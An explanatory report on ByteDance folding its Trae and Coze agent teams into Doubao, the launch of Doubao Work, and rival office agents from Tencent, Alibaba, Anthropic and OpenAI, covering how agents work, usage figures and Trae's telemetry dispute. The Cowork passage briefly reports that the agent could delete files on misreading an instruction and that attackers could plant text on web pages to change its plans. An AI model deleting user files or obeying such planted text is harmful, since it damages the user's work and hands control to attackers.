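# ByteDance's merger of the Trae and Coze teams into Doubao and the launch of Doubao Work (August 2026)

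## What office agents are, and the ByteDance businesses involved

On 24 August 2026, news reports said that ByteDance, the Beijing company that owns TikTok, was moving two teams into the group that runs its chatbot, Doubao. The teams make Trae, a tool for writing software, and Coze, a tool for building AI agents. The next day ByteDance released Doubao Work, an agent that handles documents, spreadsheets and other office tasks and connects to Feishu, the company's workplace software (TechNode, *ByteDance launches Doubao Work with Feishu integration and 30-day free access*, 2026). The news of the merger came from unnamed people who knew the plans, according to Jing Daily's *ByteDance folds AI tools Into Doubao super-app to fight Tencent*, but ByteDance did not dispute it. The company told Caixin that it wanted to coordinate its products and technical resources better, and that existing users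 would keep their rights and services (*ByteDance Consolidates AI Office Tools Around Doubao*, 2026).

Both steps drew attention mainly because of money. Around the Chinese New Year holiday in February 2026, China's internet companies were still spending heavily to win ordinary users. According to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China’s Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI* (2026), Tencent gave away 1 billion yuan (about $149 million) in cash through its assistant Yuanbao, and Alibaba spent 3 billion yuan on free food, shopping and entertainment for users of its assistant Qwen. Older internet businesses could spend money to attract an audience and then sell advertising to it, because each additional user cost almost nothing. With a large AI model, every question takes computing time, so costs rise as the audience grows. Employers looked like better customers, but they may not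 be, at least not soon. Zhang Fa'en, chief scientist at the Chinese firm AInnovation, told Yicai that companies in China are not yet in the habit of paying for online software, and that they buy it to cut costs, not to experiment.

### Doubao, Feishu, Volcano Engine and Seed

Doubao is ByteDance's general AI assistant, an app that answers people's questions. ByteDance launched it in August 2023, as Chow notes in *ByteDance chatbot Doubao still China’s most popular AI app*. Since August 2026, the name has also referred to the group that runs the company's office and coding agents.

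Doubao already had a very large audience before the merger. The research firm QuestMobile counted 382.3 million Doubao users in June 2026, compared with 167.2 million for Qwen and 130 million for the chatbot from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Caixin (2026) put Doubao's growth over the year at 172 per cent, which implies about 140 million users in June 2025. Doubao ranked sixteenth among all Chinese apps, according to *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026) by the technology desk of the news site Ifeng (凤凰网科技). The messaging app WeChat ranked first, with 1.154 billion users.

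These counts cover only standalone AI apps. QuestMobile separately measures AI features inside other apps and the assistants that phone makers build in (TechNode, 2026). The same report gives a total of 499 million users for all standalone AI apps in May, but the figures for the top three add up to 679 million. Many people must therefore use more than one of them, so Doubao's lead in users does not mean that those users have chosen it over the other apps.

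Feishu, which ByteDance sells outside China as Lark, is a suite of workplace software that combines chat, documents, meetings and calendars. It was one of the company's six main business units, alongside TikTok, until July 2026, when ByteDance divided it between Doubao and Volcano Engine. Feishu is valuable for an office agent because a firm that runs on it has most of its conversations, files and appointments in one place.

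Volcano Engine is ByteDance's cloud business. Its services include online access to AI models, which companies pay for by the amount of text processed. This is known as "model as a service" (MaaS). Volcano Engine holds nearly half of the Chinese MaaS market, according to KrASIA's *How ByteDance’s Volcano Engine holds nearly half of China’s MaaS market*. That share, measured by the research firm IDC, excludes traffic from ByteDance's own products, including Doubao and Feishu.

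Seed is the ByteDance research division that develops the models, which carry the division's name (Seed2.0, for example). According to ByteDance Seed, the division was set up in 2023, has laboratories in China, Singapore and the United States, and provides models for Doubao, Coze and dozens of other uses. Fortune (2026) observed that Alibaba has won many outside developers over to its Qwen models, while ByteDance has kept most of its models proprietary and competed on product design.

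### How an agent works

An agent is an AI system that takes a goal from its user, chooses its own steps, and works with tools until it delivers a result. An office agent does this for workplace tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, research, forms and messages. A chatbot responds to the user's text with text or code, and the user decides what to do next. In an interview that KrASIA cites, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman described the industry's next stage as a move from that exchange to agents that run inside companies and complete many types of work.

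The model inside an agent is much the same sort of thing as the model inside a chatbot. It reads text, and often images, and it writes text. It cannot open a file. The ability to act comes from an ordinary program that surrounds the model and passes things back and forth:

1. The program gives the model the user's goal, together with a list of tools and a short description of each: read a file, search the web, change a cell in a spreadsheet, send a message.
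2. The model writes a plan, which may be a few lines long.
3. The model writes a tool call. This is a piece of text in a fixed format that names one tool and supplies the details, such as which file to read.
4. The program runs the tool and adds the output to the text in front of the model.
5. The model reads that output. If it fits the plan, the model writes the next call. If the file is missing or the figures do not add up, the model can revise the plan or try another tool.
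6. When the model judges the task complete, it writes the result instead of another call, and the program delivers it.

Steps three to five may repeat a few times or several hundred times. The program can also stop partway if the task reaches a time or cost limit or if the next action needs the user's consent.

An agent's reliability depends much on step five, correction. If an agent gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, its errors are independent, and one uncaught error spoils the result, it will complete a ten-step task correctly only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95^10). If it notices and repairs half of its errors, the figure rises to about 78 per cent. Real errors don't fit these assumptions exactly, and some matter more than others, but the calculation shows why a model that writes excellent single answers can still make a poor agent.

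A workflow, which is older and simpler than an agent, is a sequence of steps that a person fixes in advance. A model carries out some of the steps. It may do difficult work within a step, such as condensing forty messages into a paragraph, but it does not choose the next step.

### One weekly report in three forms

For example, a manager fitting out a new shop might owe her company a one-page report every Friday on what the team finished, what is late and what it has spent. The team tracks its tasks in a spreadsheet, where the fire inspection is wrongly marked "done" this week. On Thursday the contractor wrote in the team chat that the inspector wants to come back on Tuesday.

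With a chatbot, the manager opens the spreadsheet, copies the rows and pastes them in with a request for a report. The chatbot returns a page within seconds, but it lists the inspection as done because the spreadsheet row marks it that way. If she remembers the contractor's message, she can mention it and ask for a new version. Then she copies the text into a document and sends it.

In the workflow case, a colleague set up a sequence some months earlier. At four o'clock every Friday, the software collects each row that has changed since the previous Friday, a model condenses the rows to 200 words, and the software puts the text into a template and posts it to the company. The manager doesn't have to do anything. However, the update lists the inspection as done, because no step checks the chat. If somebody renames the status column, the sequence may stop or post an empty page.

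The manager gives the agent one instruction: prepare this week's report on the shop and check it. The agent plans to read the spreadsheet, then last week's report for the layout. In the spreadsheet, it finds that one inspection marked finished has no certificate attached, while the other finished inspections do. It then searches the chat for "inspection", a step that wasn't in its plan, and finds the contractor's message. It moves the inspection to the list of late work, adds up the spending, writes the report and hands it over with a note about the spreadsheet row it overruled.

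| Decision | Chatbot | Workflow | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which files to read | The manager | The colleague, months earlier | The agent |
| Whether to look into the missing certificate | The manager, if she spots it | Nobody | The agent |
| When the report is finished | The manager | The colleague, by fixing the last step | The agent, subject to the manager's review |

A workflow is sometimes the better choice. On another Friday, the same agent might skip the search, or find an older message and report the wrong date. The workflow does the same thing each week, so its builder can test it once and leave it alone. For a predictable report, the workflow is cheaper and safer. The agent is more useful when the difficult part of the job changes from week to week and nobody could have written down the steps beforehand. Developers also combine the two, so that a workflow hands one of its steps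 to an agent, or an agent starts a workflow as one of its tools.

### Skills, connectors and tokens

A skill is a stored set of instructions, standards and templates that an agent loads for one kind of task. With one, the agent in the example does not have to guess how the company likes its reports. The manager's skill might set the order of the headings and require a new date for every late item. A connector lets an agent read from or write to another program or service, here the spreadsheet and the team chat. The agent needs the right connector to get the data, and the skill to lay out the report so that the manager does not have to rearrange it.

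A token is a piece of a word, and suppliers charge by the token for what a model reads and writes. Agents use far more tokens than chatbots do because they work in a loop, and at each round the model reads the whole record of the task so far. If the record starts at 2,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 each round, the model reads 2,000 tokens in the first round, 4,000 in the second and 20,000 in the tenth, which makes 110,000 over the ten rounds. A chatbot that answers one 2,000-token question reads only 2,000. Suppliers often charge less for text that a model has read before, so the bill grows more slowly than the token count.

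This both costs ByteDance money and brings in income. *ByteDance-backed Volcano Engine says Doubao model hits 120t daily tokens* (Cheng, 2026) reports that daily use of the Doubao models had passed 120 trillion tokens by the beginning of April 2026. *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (Beijing Municipal Government, 2026), a summary of the first half of the year, reports that it had passed 180 trillion. Volcano Engine had meanwhile raised its target for the year's income from models, previously 10 billion yuan. *ByteDance daily token usage tops 100 trillion as AI race heats up* (CnTechPost, 2026) attributes the higher target partly to the popularity of agents.

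### Counting users and income

Daily active users (DAU) is the number of different people who use a product in a day, and monthly active users (MAU) is the number who use it in a month. Someone who opens an app every day and someone who opens it once that month each add one to the MAU, so the two figures are best read together.

In September 2026, for example, QuestMobile counted 419 million monthly users for Doubao and 158 million for Qwen, a lead of less than three to one. But on 30 September, 181 million people used Doubao and 29 million used Qwen, a lead of more than six to one, according to the DoNews writer 杨 (2026) in *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告*. About 43 per cent of Doubao's monthly users used it that day, compared with 18 per cent of Qwen's.

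The daily figures also complicate the claim that the holiday spending was wasted. Yicai Global reports that daily users peaked at 145 million for Doubao and 73.5 million for Qwen during the February campaigns, and that the traffic faded almost as quickly as it had come. The September figure for Qwen supports this. Doubao may have lost users in the spring, but by autumn it was well above its holiday peak. The comparison is loose because Yicai Global does not name the source of its February figures, and Fortune reports 100 million daily users for Doubao over the same holiday.

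Press reports on office software often quote monthly visits instead of the number of users, as eWeek's *ByteDance Doubao Work* (2026) does for Tencent's rival product WorkBuddy. One employee who opens a program on twenty working days can account for twenty visits.

Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is current subscription income expressed as a yearly rate. It is a projection that depends on the period a company uses. Tencent annualizes its latest seven days of sales, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance Tout AI Office App Gains as User Numbers Surge* (2026). By that method, a product that takes in 7 million yuan in a week has an ARR of 365 million yuan, even if it has existed for only a month. A week of discounts can raise the figure, and so can annual prepayments if the company counts them in full as that week's sales.

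According to Caixin, ByteDance reported in July 2026 that its language-model business had reached a yearly rate of $4 billion, based on average consumption that month, or about $333 million for the month. Because customers can cut their usage at any time, this figure is not annual recurring revenue (ARR) in the strict sense and is not directly comparable with a rival's subscription income.

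## 2023 to early 2026: Coze and Trae as separate products

Coze began as a tool for building chatbots without programming, and Trae began as a code editor. Both teams kept adding features, and by the middle of 2026 each product had an agent that office workers could ask for a report or a set of slides.

### Building an application in Coze

ByteDance launched Coze abroad in December 2023 and in China on 1 February 2024. Flow, a new AI department at ByteDance that had already released Doubao, developed it. Coze resembled OpenAI's GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT that customers can make, but OpenAI did not officially offer its services in China, according to Feng's *TikTok owner ByteDance launches its answer to OpenAI's GPTs*. Days before the Chinese launch, ByteDance's chief executive criticised employees as "too slow to react" to ChatGPT, according to TechNode's *ByteDance launches GPTs-like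 chatbot developing platform* (2024). An early test in China Money Network's *ByteDance's AI platform Coze falls short in testing* (2024) found Coze well behind ChatGPT, though it had some features that other products lacked.

The simplest Coze bot consists of a written instruction, some reference documents and a few plugins, which are ready-made links to outside services. For longer jobs, the user builds a workflow on a canvas, a blank area of the screen. Each step is a node, a box that the user drags onto the canvas and connects to other boxes, as Coze Studio's documentation explains. DoNews' *份额第一却被字节下线* uses the example of a daily industry briefing for colleagues. To build one, a user would go through roughly these stages:

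1. She places a start node and sets what each run begins with, such as the name of the industry and the date.
2. She adds a search node and lists the news sources.
3. She adds a node with fixed rules, which keeps only the past day's articles and drops duplicates.
4. She adds a model node, with an instruction to sort the remaining articles by topic and draw out the main points.
5. She connects the nodes, so that the output of one becomes the input of the next. She can add a branch, for instance to send a one-line notice if no articles are left.
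6. She runs the workflow and checks what each node produced.
7. She publishes it to Doubao, Feishu or a WeChat account, or lets another program call it.

Before Coze, a business team would have had to explain the job to a developer and wait for a program.

The models of the time could summarise an article, but they could not reliably produce the whole briefing. On the canvas, ordinary code could handle steps with exact answers, such as checking a date, the same way every time, so the model only had to sort and summarise. If a briefing takes six steps and a model does them all, getting each one right nine times in ten, it produces a correct briefing about 53 per cent of the time (0.9^6). If code handles four of the steps without error, the figure rises to 81 per cent (0.9^2).

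Fixed steps also made mistakes easier to find. If the briefing left out an important story, the user could check each node's output to see whether the search missed it, the filter removed it or the model dropped it.

But a workflow can handle only the cases its builder foresaw, as with the weekly shop report. A model that is good at using tools can choose its own steps, so DoNews describes the drag-and-drop workflow as a temporary product of weak models. That seems right for one-off research, but less so for routine checks, where fixed steps still have advantages.

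### Coze's users and customers

Coze found an audience quickly. About 4.58 million people used it in June 2025, according to figures from the research firm Feifan that DoNews cites via the technology site InfoQ. That was about 3 per cent of Doubao's audience at the time, although the two counts come from different firms. DoNews, citing the business news site 36Kr, also reports that Coze led China's market for public-cloud agent-building platforms in 2025, with a 19.3 per cent share. Suppliers run these platforms on their own servers and rent them out. Coze's small leading share means it had many competitors, and neither its user count nor its market share shows whether it made money.

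In July 2025 ByteDance open-sourced two parts of Coze: Coze Studio, which contains the canvas, and Coze Loop, a tool for testing and monitoring agents. Companies with their own engineers could now run Coze on their own machines, which made it easier to adopt but also gave demanding customers an alternative to a subscription. DoNews argues that independent platforms lose people with simple jobs to free general assistants, and also lose heavy users, who test an idea on the platform and then build their own system to keep control of their data. The argument is plausible, but ByteDance has not published Coze's revenue from companies, its renewal rate or its costs, as DoNews acknowledges.

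ByteDance was still developing the paid version in July 2026, a little over three months before it announced the closure of the existing company plans. It raised the monthly price of the standard company plan from 498 to 980 yuan and the number of included seats from two to five. The price per seat fell from 249 to 196 yuan, but a team of two had to pay almost twice as much.

### From bots to Coze Space

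By early 2024, people had made thousands of chatbot-style applications with such tools. The Coze team came to think that users wanted help with actual work, according to KrASIA's *ByteDance launches Coze, its new AI agent platform, in beta*. On 18 April 2025, ByteDance opened a test version of Coze Space, where a user states a goal and an agent works out the steps. Within hours, demand exceeded the computing power ByteDance had set aside. The team took this as confirmation of its view, though demand on the first evening could just as well have come from curiosity.

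Coze Space offered a general agent and "expert agents" for particular kinds of tasks. It supported the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connectors, and could work with Lark and the map service Amap. The team chose its models based on how well they used tools. According to TechNode's *TikTok's owner ByteDance launches internal beta for Coze Space* (2025), the team first tried outside models such as DeepSeek-R1 but found them limited at calling tools. It tested six Chinese models and chose a group of ByteDance's own, led by Doubao 1.5 Pro.

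Coze 2.0, released in January 2026, added skills, a marketplace where developers could sell them, and a planning feature for longer tasks. It kept the canvas, but new users no longer had to start there.

### Trae's editor and agent mode

Trae (which ByteDance spells TRAE) launched on 20 January 2025, at first only for Macs. ByteDance released it through a Singapore subsidiary and included free use of two American models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance Launches Trae AI Coding Tool for Developers*. A Chinese version followed in March. By July, Trae had more than 1 million monthly users, according to TRAE (2025), a recap of a launch event.

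Trae is an integrated development environment (IDE), a program for writing, running and correcting code. ByteDance built it from the open-source parts of Microsoft's Visual Studio Code, so developers could bring over their settings and extensions. Its AI works in three ways. Cue, the completion feature, suggests the next edit as a developer types. Chat answers questions about the code, such as where a booking page checks dates. With the agent, first called Builder, a developer describes a result, such as making the page reject past dates, and the agent finds the relevant files and changes them.

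In July 2025 Trae 2.0 added SOLO, a mode in which the agent also controls the browser and the terminal, the window for typed commands. The launch text on Product Hunt's *Trae 2.0* contrasts it with IDE mode, in which the AI stays in a chat panel while the developer works. A later version, SOLO Coder, put a plan before the work. As *TRAE Work Explained* (2026) describes it, a large change to an existing program goes like this:

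1. The developer types "/plan" and describes the change.
2. The agent reads the project and writes a plan that lists the files to change, the steps and the risks. It does not edit anything yet.
3. The developer corrects the plan or approves it.
4. The agent makes the changes. It can give separate parts of a large task to sub-agents, which work at the same time.
5. The developer goes through the changes file by file and accepts or rejects them.

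For bigger projects, the "/spec" command produces three documents before coding starts: a design, a task list and a checklist for judging the result.

In 2025, ByteDance released Trae Agent, an open-source command-line tool (CLI). The developer types an instruction into the terminal, and the agent works on the files in the current project. The basic command is `trae-cli run "your task"`, according to GitLink's *Trae Agent*. The tool can save a record of every model call and action, so a developer can trace where a run went wrong. Because it runs without an editing window, another program can also start it, for example whenever someone reports a bug.

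### How Trae Agent chose between several repairs

Gao, Tian, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Trae Agent*, described the method behind the tool's best-known result. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. The agent receives a description of the problem and the program's code, and must produce a patch, a set of code changes that fixes the problem. Hidden tests then check whether the patch works.

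The team started from the fact that a model solves about the same number of problems each time it attempts the whole set, but not the same problems. Combining several attempts can therefore solve more problems than a single attempt, if the correct patches can be identified. Trae Agent does this in three stages.

First, a coder agent makes several independent attempts. In each one it reads the problem, finds the relevant files, reproduces the bug, looks for the cause, writes a patch, reruns the test and summarises its work. The team set the models to vary their answers more than usual so that the attempts would differ.

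Next, the system removes weak candidates. It strips out spacing and comments, discards duplicate patches, and runs the rest against tests that the original program passed. It removes any patch that fails one of these tests, because the patch has probably damaged something else. If every patch fails, the system keeps them all, because the tests may be out of date.

Finally, a selector agent reads the surrounding code, writes new tests and runs them on the remaining patches, with a limit of 30 rounds. The system repeats the selection as many times as there were original candidates and takes a majority vote. It stops early if the first half of the votes agree.

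The experiment used three patches per problem from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Augment and DeiBase are earlier methods that ask a model to compare or score the patches without running anything.

| How the patch is chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| At random | 61.33% |
| DeiBase | 62.33% |
| Augment | 63.13% |
| Trae Agent | 66.40% |
| Perfect choice every time | 70.00% |

Perfect selection would have scored 8.67 percentage points higher than random choice, and Trae Agent scored 5.07 points higher. Trae Agent was still improving with ten candidate patches, whereas a simpler selector in earlier work by the ByteDance Software Engineering Lab did best with five or six and got worse with more. The method takes more computing time, since three candidates require three full attempts and up to three rounds of selection. The 61 per cent in the first row is a better guide to what one attempt achieved.

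Trae Agent ranked first on the public leaderboard in July 2025 with a score of 75.20 per cent. According to TRAE, the top-ranked version used Anthropic's Claude 4, so the result reflected an American model as well as ByteDance's method. An entry dated 28 September, based on ByteDance's own Doubao-Seed-Code model, scored 78.80 per cent on the same test. Trae Agent had lost the lead by December 2025, when a single agent reached 79.2 per cent, according to *TestGRAD* (2026), a paper on choosing between patches.

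### Complaints about Trae's data collection

In spring 2025 the security firm Unit 221B examined Trae's telemetry, the data that a program automatically sends its maker about its operation and use. According to the firm's *Unveiling Trae*, the editor contacted ByteDance's servers about every 30 seconds, even when nobody was using it, and sent an identifier that stayed the same after reinstallation. Trae's components also passed whole files to one another on the user's computer, but Unit 221B could not establish whether the contents also went to ByteDance.

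In July, a GitHub user made a second complaint, about the setting that turns off telemetry. With telemetry off, Trae still contacted servers about 500 times in seven minutes and sent roughly 26 megabytes, according to Neowin's *ByteDance's VS Code fork Trae is a resource hog*. The data included hardware details, hours of activity and the features used. The OECD listed the case in its database of AI incidents as a significant privacy violation. However, an AI system wrote the summary in the OECD's *ByteDance AI Coding Tool Trae IDE Secretly Collects User Data Despite Opt-Outs* (2025), so the listing adds little evidence beyond the original tests.

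ByteDance replied on 30 July by changing the text beside the telemetry switch. Windows Central's *ByteDance clarifies concerns over Trae, its fork of Microsoft’s Visual Studio Code* reproduces the new wording, which states that the switch covers only the part of the program that comes from Visual Studio Code and that Trae's other tools continue to send data. This confirmed the main complaint, that the switch did not turn off all telemetry. The same user had also accused Trae of silencing people who discussed tracking in its online forum, but this was mistaken. A filter against cryptocurrency posts had reacted to the word "tokens".

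According to Trae's own account of its data practices, it temporarily uploads a project's code to its servers and converts it into embeddings, lists of numbers that help the software find related passages. It then deletes the readable code and keeps the embeddings. Users can exclude particular files from the upload. ByteDance may also use chats, including pieces of code, to train models unless the user turns on a setting called Privacy Mode. Even in that mode, Trae collects some telemetry to keep the product running. Trae says it stores data in the United States, Singapore and Malaysia.

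### From SOLO to TRAE Work

A coding agent has much of what an office agent needs. It can read a folder of files, plan a long task, check its own output, and write a short program to clean up a spreadsheet or draw a chart. Trae soon began to offer SOLO to people who were not programmers. In a press release, Trae said that product managers, designers and entrepreneurs could describe an idea in ordinary language and receive a working prototype with documentation.

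In February 2026 Trae introduced token-based pricing, with plans from $3 to $100 a month. On 31 March it released SOLO as a separate desktop and web application, which had become TRAE Work by late June. Its Code mode kept the programming agents. In Work mode, a user could upload a research paper, a spreadsheet and some images and ask for a presentation, turn a recording into meeting notes, or schedule a weekly progress report. A Design mode for drafts and clickable prototypes came later, and IT Brief UK then described TRAE Work and the original editor as the brand's two main products.

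ByteDance now had two teams building agents for reports, slides and data analysis, in addition to Doubao. Both teams belonged to the company's Product R&D and Engineering Architecture department until August 2026, when ByteDance moved them into the Doubao group. Coze had worked alongside Doubao before, under Flow in early 2024.

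## January to August 2026: Tencent and Alibaba build office agents first

While ByteDance was extending Trae and Coze towards office work, other companies began selling agents made only for it. The American company Anthropic released Claude Cowork in January 2026, Tencent followed with WorkBuddy in March, and OpenAI released ChatGPT Work in July. Each company built its product from a coding agent it already had.

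### Coding agents for people who don't code

Anthropic built Cowork after seeing programmers use its coding agent, Claude Code, for many other tasks. According to Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026), the user gives Claude access to a folder on her computer, where Claude can read, change and create files. It might turn screenshots into a spreadsheet of expenses, for example. Claude makes a plan, keeps her informed as it works, and lets her queue more tasks. It can't open folders she hasn't shared, and it asks before taking significant actions. Even so, Anthropic warned that Claude could delete files if it misread an instruction, and that attackers could plant text on a web page to change its plans (prompt injection).

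The first version was available only to Max plan subscribers on Macs. Anthropic opened it to most other paying customers within weeks and added Windows support on 10 February.

OpenAI had seen the same thing with its coding agent, Codex. More than 5 million people used it every week, and over 1 million of them used it for work other than software, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). ChatGPT Work, released on 9 July, gathers material from programs such as Slack, Microsoft Teams and Google Drive and turns it into documents, spreadsheets or slides. It can work for hours or repeat a task on a schedule, for example updating a meeting agenda each week from new Slack messages.

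OpenAI clarified in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that tasks started on the web or a phone run in the cloud, while the desktop app can also use local files. At launch, cloud tasks did not appear in the desktop app, so someone who started a report on her phone could continue it in a browser but not in the desktop app's Work mode.

Alibaba at first built separate products for agents that run on the user's computer and agents that run in the cloud. A local agent can reach the user's files but stops when the computer is shut down, while a cloud agent can continue overnight but can access only what the user has uploaded or connected.

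### Why Chinese companies turned to paid office work

The consumer campaigns of February 2026 had brought large audiences that soon shrank. Tencent's Yuanbao peaked at 40.5 million daily users, far behind Doubao and Qwen. Tencent's adjusted operating profit for the first quarter rose 9 per cent year on year to 75.6 billion yuan, Yicai Global reports, but would have risen 17 per cent to 84.4 billion without the cost of five new AI products.

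The difference of 8.8 billion yuan is about a tenth of the higher figure. Tencent's New Year cash gifts can account for only about 1 billion of it, and the rest presumably went to computing, staff and other marketing. The sum includes early spending on office agents as well as consumer AI, since the five products are Yuanbao, the Hy models, CodeBuddy (Tencent's coding agent), WorkBuddy and QClaw.

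Office agents looked easier to sell because a buyer can check whether a task is finished and estimate how much time it saved. DoNews' *WorkBuddy 跑出来后，钉钉飞书放下了“入口”执念* (2026) makes this argument and gives the price of WorkBuddy's standard company edition as 198 yuan per person per month. If an employee costs her company 100 yuan an hour, the agent has to save her about two hours a month to cover the subscription, and she has to spend those hours on something useful for the company to gain. A buyer can't make the same calculation for an app that people use for conversation or horoscopes.

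Alibaba first rolled out QoderWork on 30 January and Tencent began testing WorkBuddy internally on 6 February, both before the New Year holiday, so the disappointing campaigns do not explain the origin of the office agents. They better explain why the companies later gave these products more money and staff. 凤凰网's *腾讯、字节、阿里，抢着给打工人配“AI助理”* (2026) says the companies generally shifted from consumers to businesses in the middle of the year and had not planned this long in advance.

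### WorkBuddy and Tencent's other software

A few members of the CodeBuddy team built an early version of WorkBuddy over a weekend in January, after Cowork came out, according to the Chinese business publication LatePost, as cited by DoNews. They kept CodeBuddy's infrastructure and replaced its programming terms with words other office workers would understand. The main screen had a single text box. More than 2,000 non-technical Tencent employees tried the agent before its release on 9 March, according to CnTechPost's *Tencent debuts WorkBuddy as easy-to-use version of OpenClaw* (2026).

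OpenClaw, an open-source agent, was then very popular among Chinese technology enthusiasts. WorkBuddy could use OpenClaw's skills but needed no configuration. A day after releasing WorkBuddy, Tencent announced a second desktop agent, QClaw, which was built on OpenClaw and took instructions through WeChat. CnTechPost's *Tencent expands desktop AI lineup with QClaw following WorkBuddy debut* (2026) describes the two as products for different needs, but their purposes overlapped considerably.

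WorkBuddy runs on the user's own computer. Users type a request, and several agents can work on it in parallel if necessary. WorkBuddy came with more than 20 skills and supported MCP connectors. Users can also send instructions from their phones through WeCom, Tencent's workplace messaging service. For example, a sales manager on a train could ask for a summary of last month's orders, and WorkBuddy would find the file on her office PC and write the summary. She would presumably have to leave the PC on.

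WeCom gives Tencent an unusual advantage because employees can use it to talk to customers who have only WeChat. In August 2025, WeCom's head said companies served more than 750 million WeChat users a day through it, DoNews reports. But WorkBuddy also worked with ByteDance's Feishu and Alibaba's DingTalk from the start, according to Chen in *Tencent launches WorkBuddy AI agent as OpenClaw craze spreads*. Tencent Cloud began selling WorkBuddy abroad on 29 May.

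From June, Tencent gradually connected more of its business software to WorkBuddy, including Tencent Docs, Tencent Meeting, email and parts of WeChat. WorkBuddy could now read a Tencent document, edit it and save the result in the same place. But Tencent did not merge the teams behind these products or decide which agent WeCom customers should use, and on 27 July WeCom began testing its own assistant, Dayuan (大圆).

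Around the beginning of August, Tencent put the Tencent Docs editor inside WorkBuddy. A user can select part of a spreadsheet beside the conversation and ask for a bar chart, and the agent adds it to the file. The editor works with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Markdown files but not PDFs. Cowork and ChatGPT Work already had a similar feature, according to 钛媒体's August hands-on test, *实测腾讯WorkBuddy*.

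The tester gave WorkBuddy a spreadsheet of more than 8,000 online orders, with two duplicate rows and dates in several formats. Within a few minutes, it had deleted the duplicates and drawn accurate charts of the types the tester wanted. However, it left dates written with slashes unchanged, although the tester had asked for every date to be in one format. This sort of error is easy to miss in a long spreadsheet, and sorting by date later may put the orders in the wrong sequence.

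WorkBuddy did worse with slides. TRAE Work and Kimi Work (from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI) produced better-looking presentations from the same report on jobs in the electric-car industry. When the tester asked WorkBuddy to shrink some numbers and redraw one chart with vertical bars, it took nine minutes, possibly longer than doing it by hand, and the new chart did not match the rest of the slides.

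In another test, the agents had to find the funding rounds of the AI developer Zhipu through Qichacha, a database of Chinese companies. TRAE Work copied the database's information correctly. WorkBuddy added material from the web, which made its answer fuller but introduced mistakes. One reviewer ran each test once, and the results depend partly on which model the user selects. Still, they suggest that WorkBuddy's lead did not come from better work.

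Tencent charges for the company edition by seat and by computing use. Each seat includes 2,000 credits, which the agent uses as it works, and customers buy more when these run out. The dedicated-cloud edition costs 316 yuan per person per month. A flat price would be risky for Tencent, because an employee who runs long tasks every day can cost it many times as much as one who asks for an occasional summary.

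### Tencent's lead in visits

WorkBuddy received 8.85 million visits from PCs in March and 20.97 million in June, when it ranked first among the desktop agents that the research firm Analysys tracked. 김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] 텐센트·알리바바·바이트댄스, AI 오피스 전면전…경쟁 핵심은 '모델' 아닌 '업무 진입점'* gives the March figure as about 8 million. Visits more than doubled either way, but WorkBuddy was on the market for only 23 days of March. Using the higher March figure, average daily visits rose roughly 80 per cent, from about 385,000 in March to about 700,000 in June. Tencent was also advertising heavily online and offline in June, so some visitors may only have been curious.

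These figures are for visits, not users. At 20 visits a month each, 20.97 million visits would mean about 1 million people, or more if many of them looked once and left. It is also unclear what counts as a visit. 김 describes visits to a website, while *China's desktop AI* (Zhu, 2026) describes visits through a PC program. By early November Tencent reported more than 10 million daily users, according to Yicai Global, so either use grew enormously after June or the visit count missed much of it.

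Tencent's products together had 32.6 million visits in June, ByteDance's 14.4 million and Alibaba's 9.2 million. Zhu puts the three companies' combined share at about 93 per cent, which implies shares of roughly 54, 24 and 15 per cent.

ByteDance ranked second, but most of its traffic came from programmers, and it had attracted relatively few office workers. DoNews identifies the Chinese version of Trae's code editor as the second most visited product and QoderWork as the third. Together they had slightly fewer visits than WorkBuddy, or around 20 million. QoderWork had at most 9.2 million, Alibaba's total, so the Trae editor had at least about 11 million, which is at least three quarters of ByteDance's traffic.

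KrASIA's *Tencent’s WorkBuddy leads office AI race* reports that WorkBuddy kept more than 80 per cent of its paid users in the first quarter. But the quarter ended 22 days after the public launch, so even someone who bought a monthly subscription on the first day would not yet have had to renew it.

### Alibaba's three agents become Qianwen Office

Alibaba opened its office agent, QoderWork, to everyone on 3 March, six days before Tencent released WorkBuddy. QoderWork runs on the user's computer and is best suited to local files. CnTechPost's *Alibaba fully opens desktop AI agent QoderWork to boost workplace productivity* (2026) gives the example of sales staff who use it to clean up data and produce reports with charts.

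MuleRun began as an internal start-up at Alibaba Cloud. It runs long tasks in the cloud, so they can continue without the user's computer.

Alibaba released Wukong on 17 March. It worked inside DingTalk, Alibaba's workplace software, which more than 20 million companies and organisations use. DingTalk holds staff lists, approval rules and calendars as well as messages. Alibaba made these available to agents by adding text commands for DingTalk's functions. An agent could then request leave or book a meeting by writing a line of text instead of finding the right button on a screen.

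Each product did part of what an office worker might want. Suppose a regional manager has sales figures on her laptop, wants an overnight comparison with competitors' prices, and needs her director to approve a discount in the morning. QoderWork could read the figures, MuleRun could run the comparison, and Wukong could send the approval request. But she would have to move the results between products herself, and no single team at Alibaba would be responsible if the final request was wrong.

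Large Chinese internet companies often let several teams build similar products and keep the best one, which they call horse racing. DoNews' *办公智能体平台“Work”大作战* (2026) describes this as the usual approach to agents at the start of the year. It is a reasonable way to explore a new market, but each team needs its own developers, computing and sales effort. 凤凰网 blames this internal competition for Alibaba's loss of its early lead. That may be partly right, though Tencent also ran two desktop agents and still led. Tencent did not move QClaw's business and some of its staff into WorkBuddy's department until 20 July.

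Alibaba began its own consolidation in early July, moving QoderWork and more than ten employees in with the Wukong and MuleRun teams under Chen Yusen. Chen had run MuleRun and had become chief executive of DingTalk in June. QoderWork became the base for the combined product, and Chen now controlled both the new agent and the company data it needed. DoNews, citing LatePost, reports that the merger was hasty at first because the three products had different technical foundations and separate user accounts.

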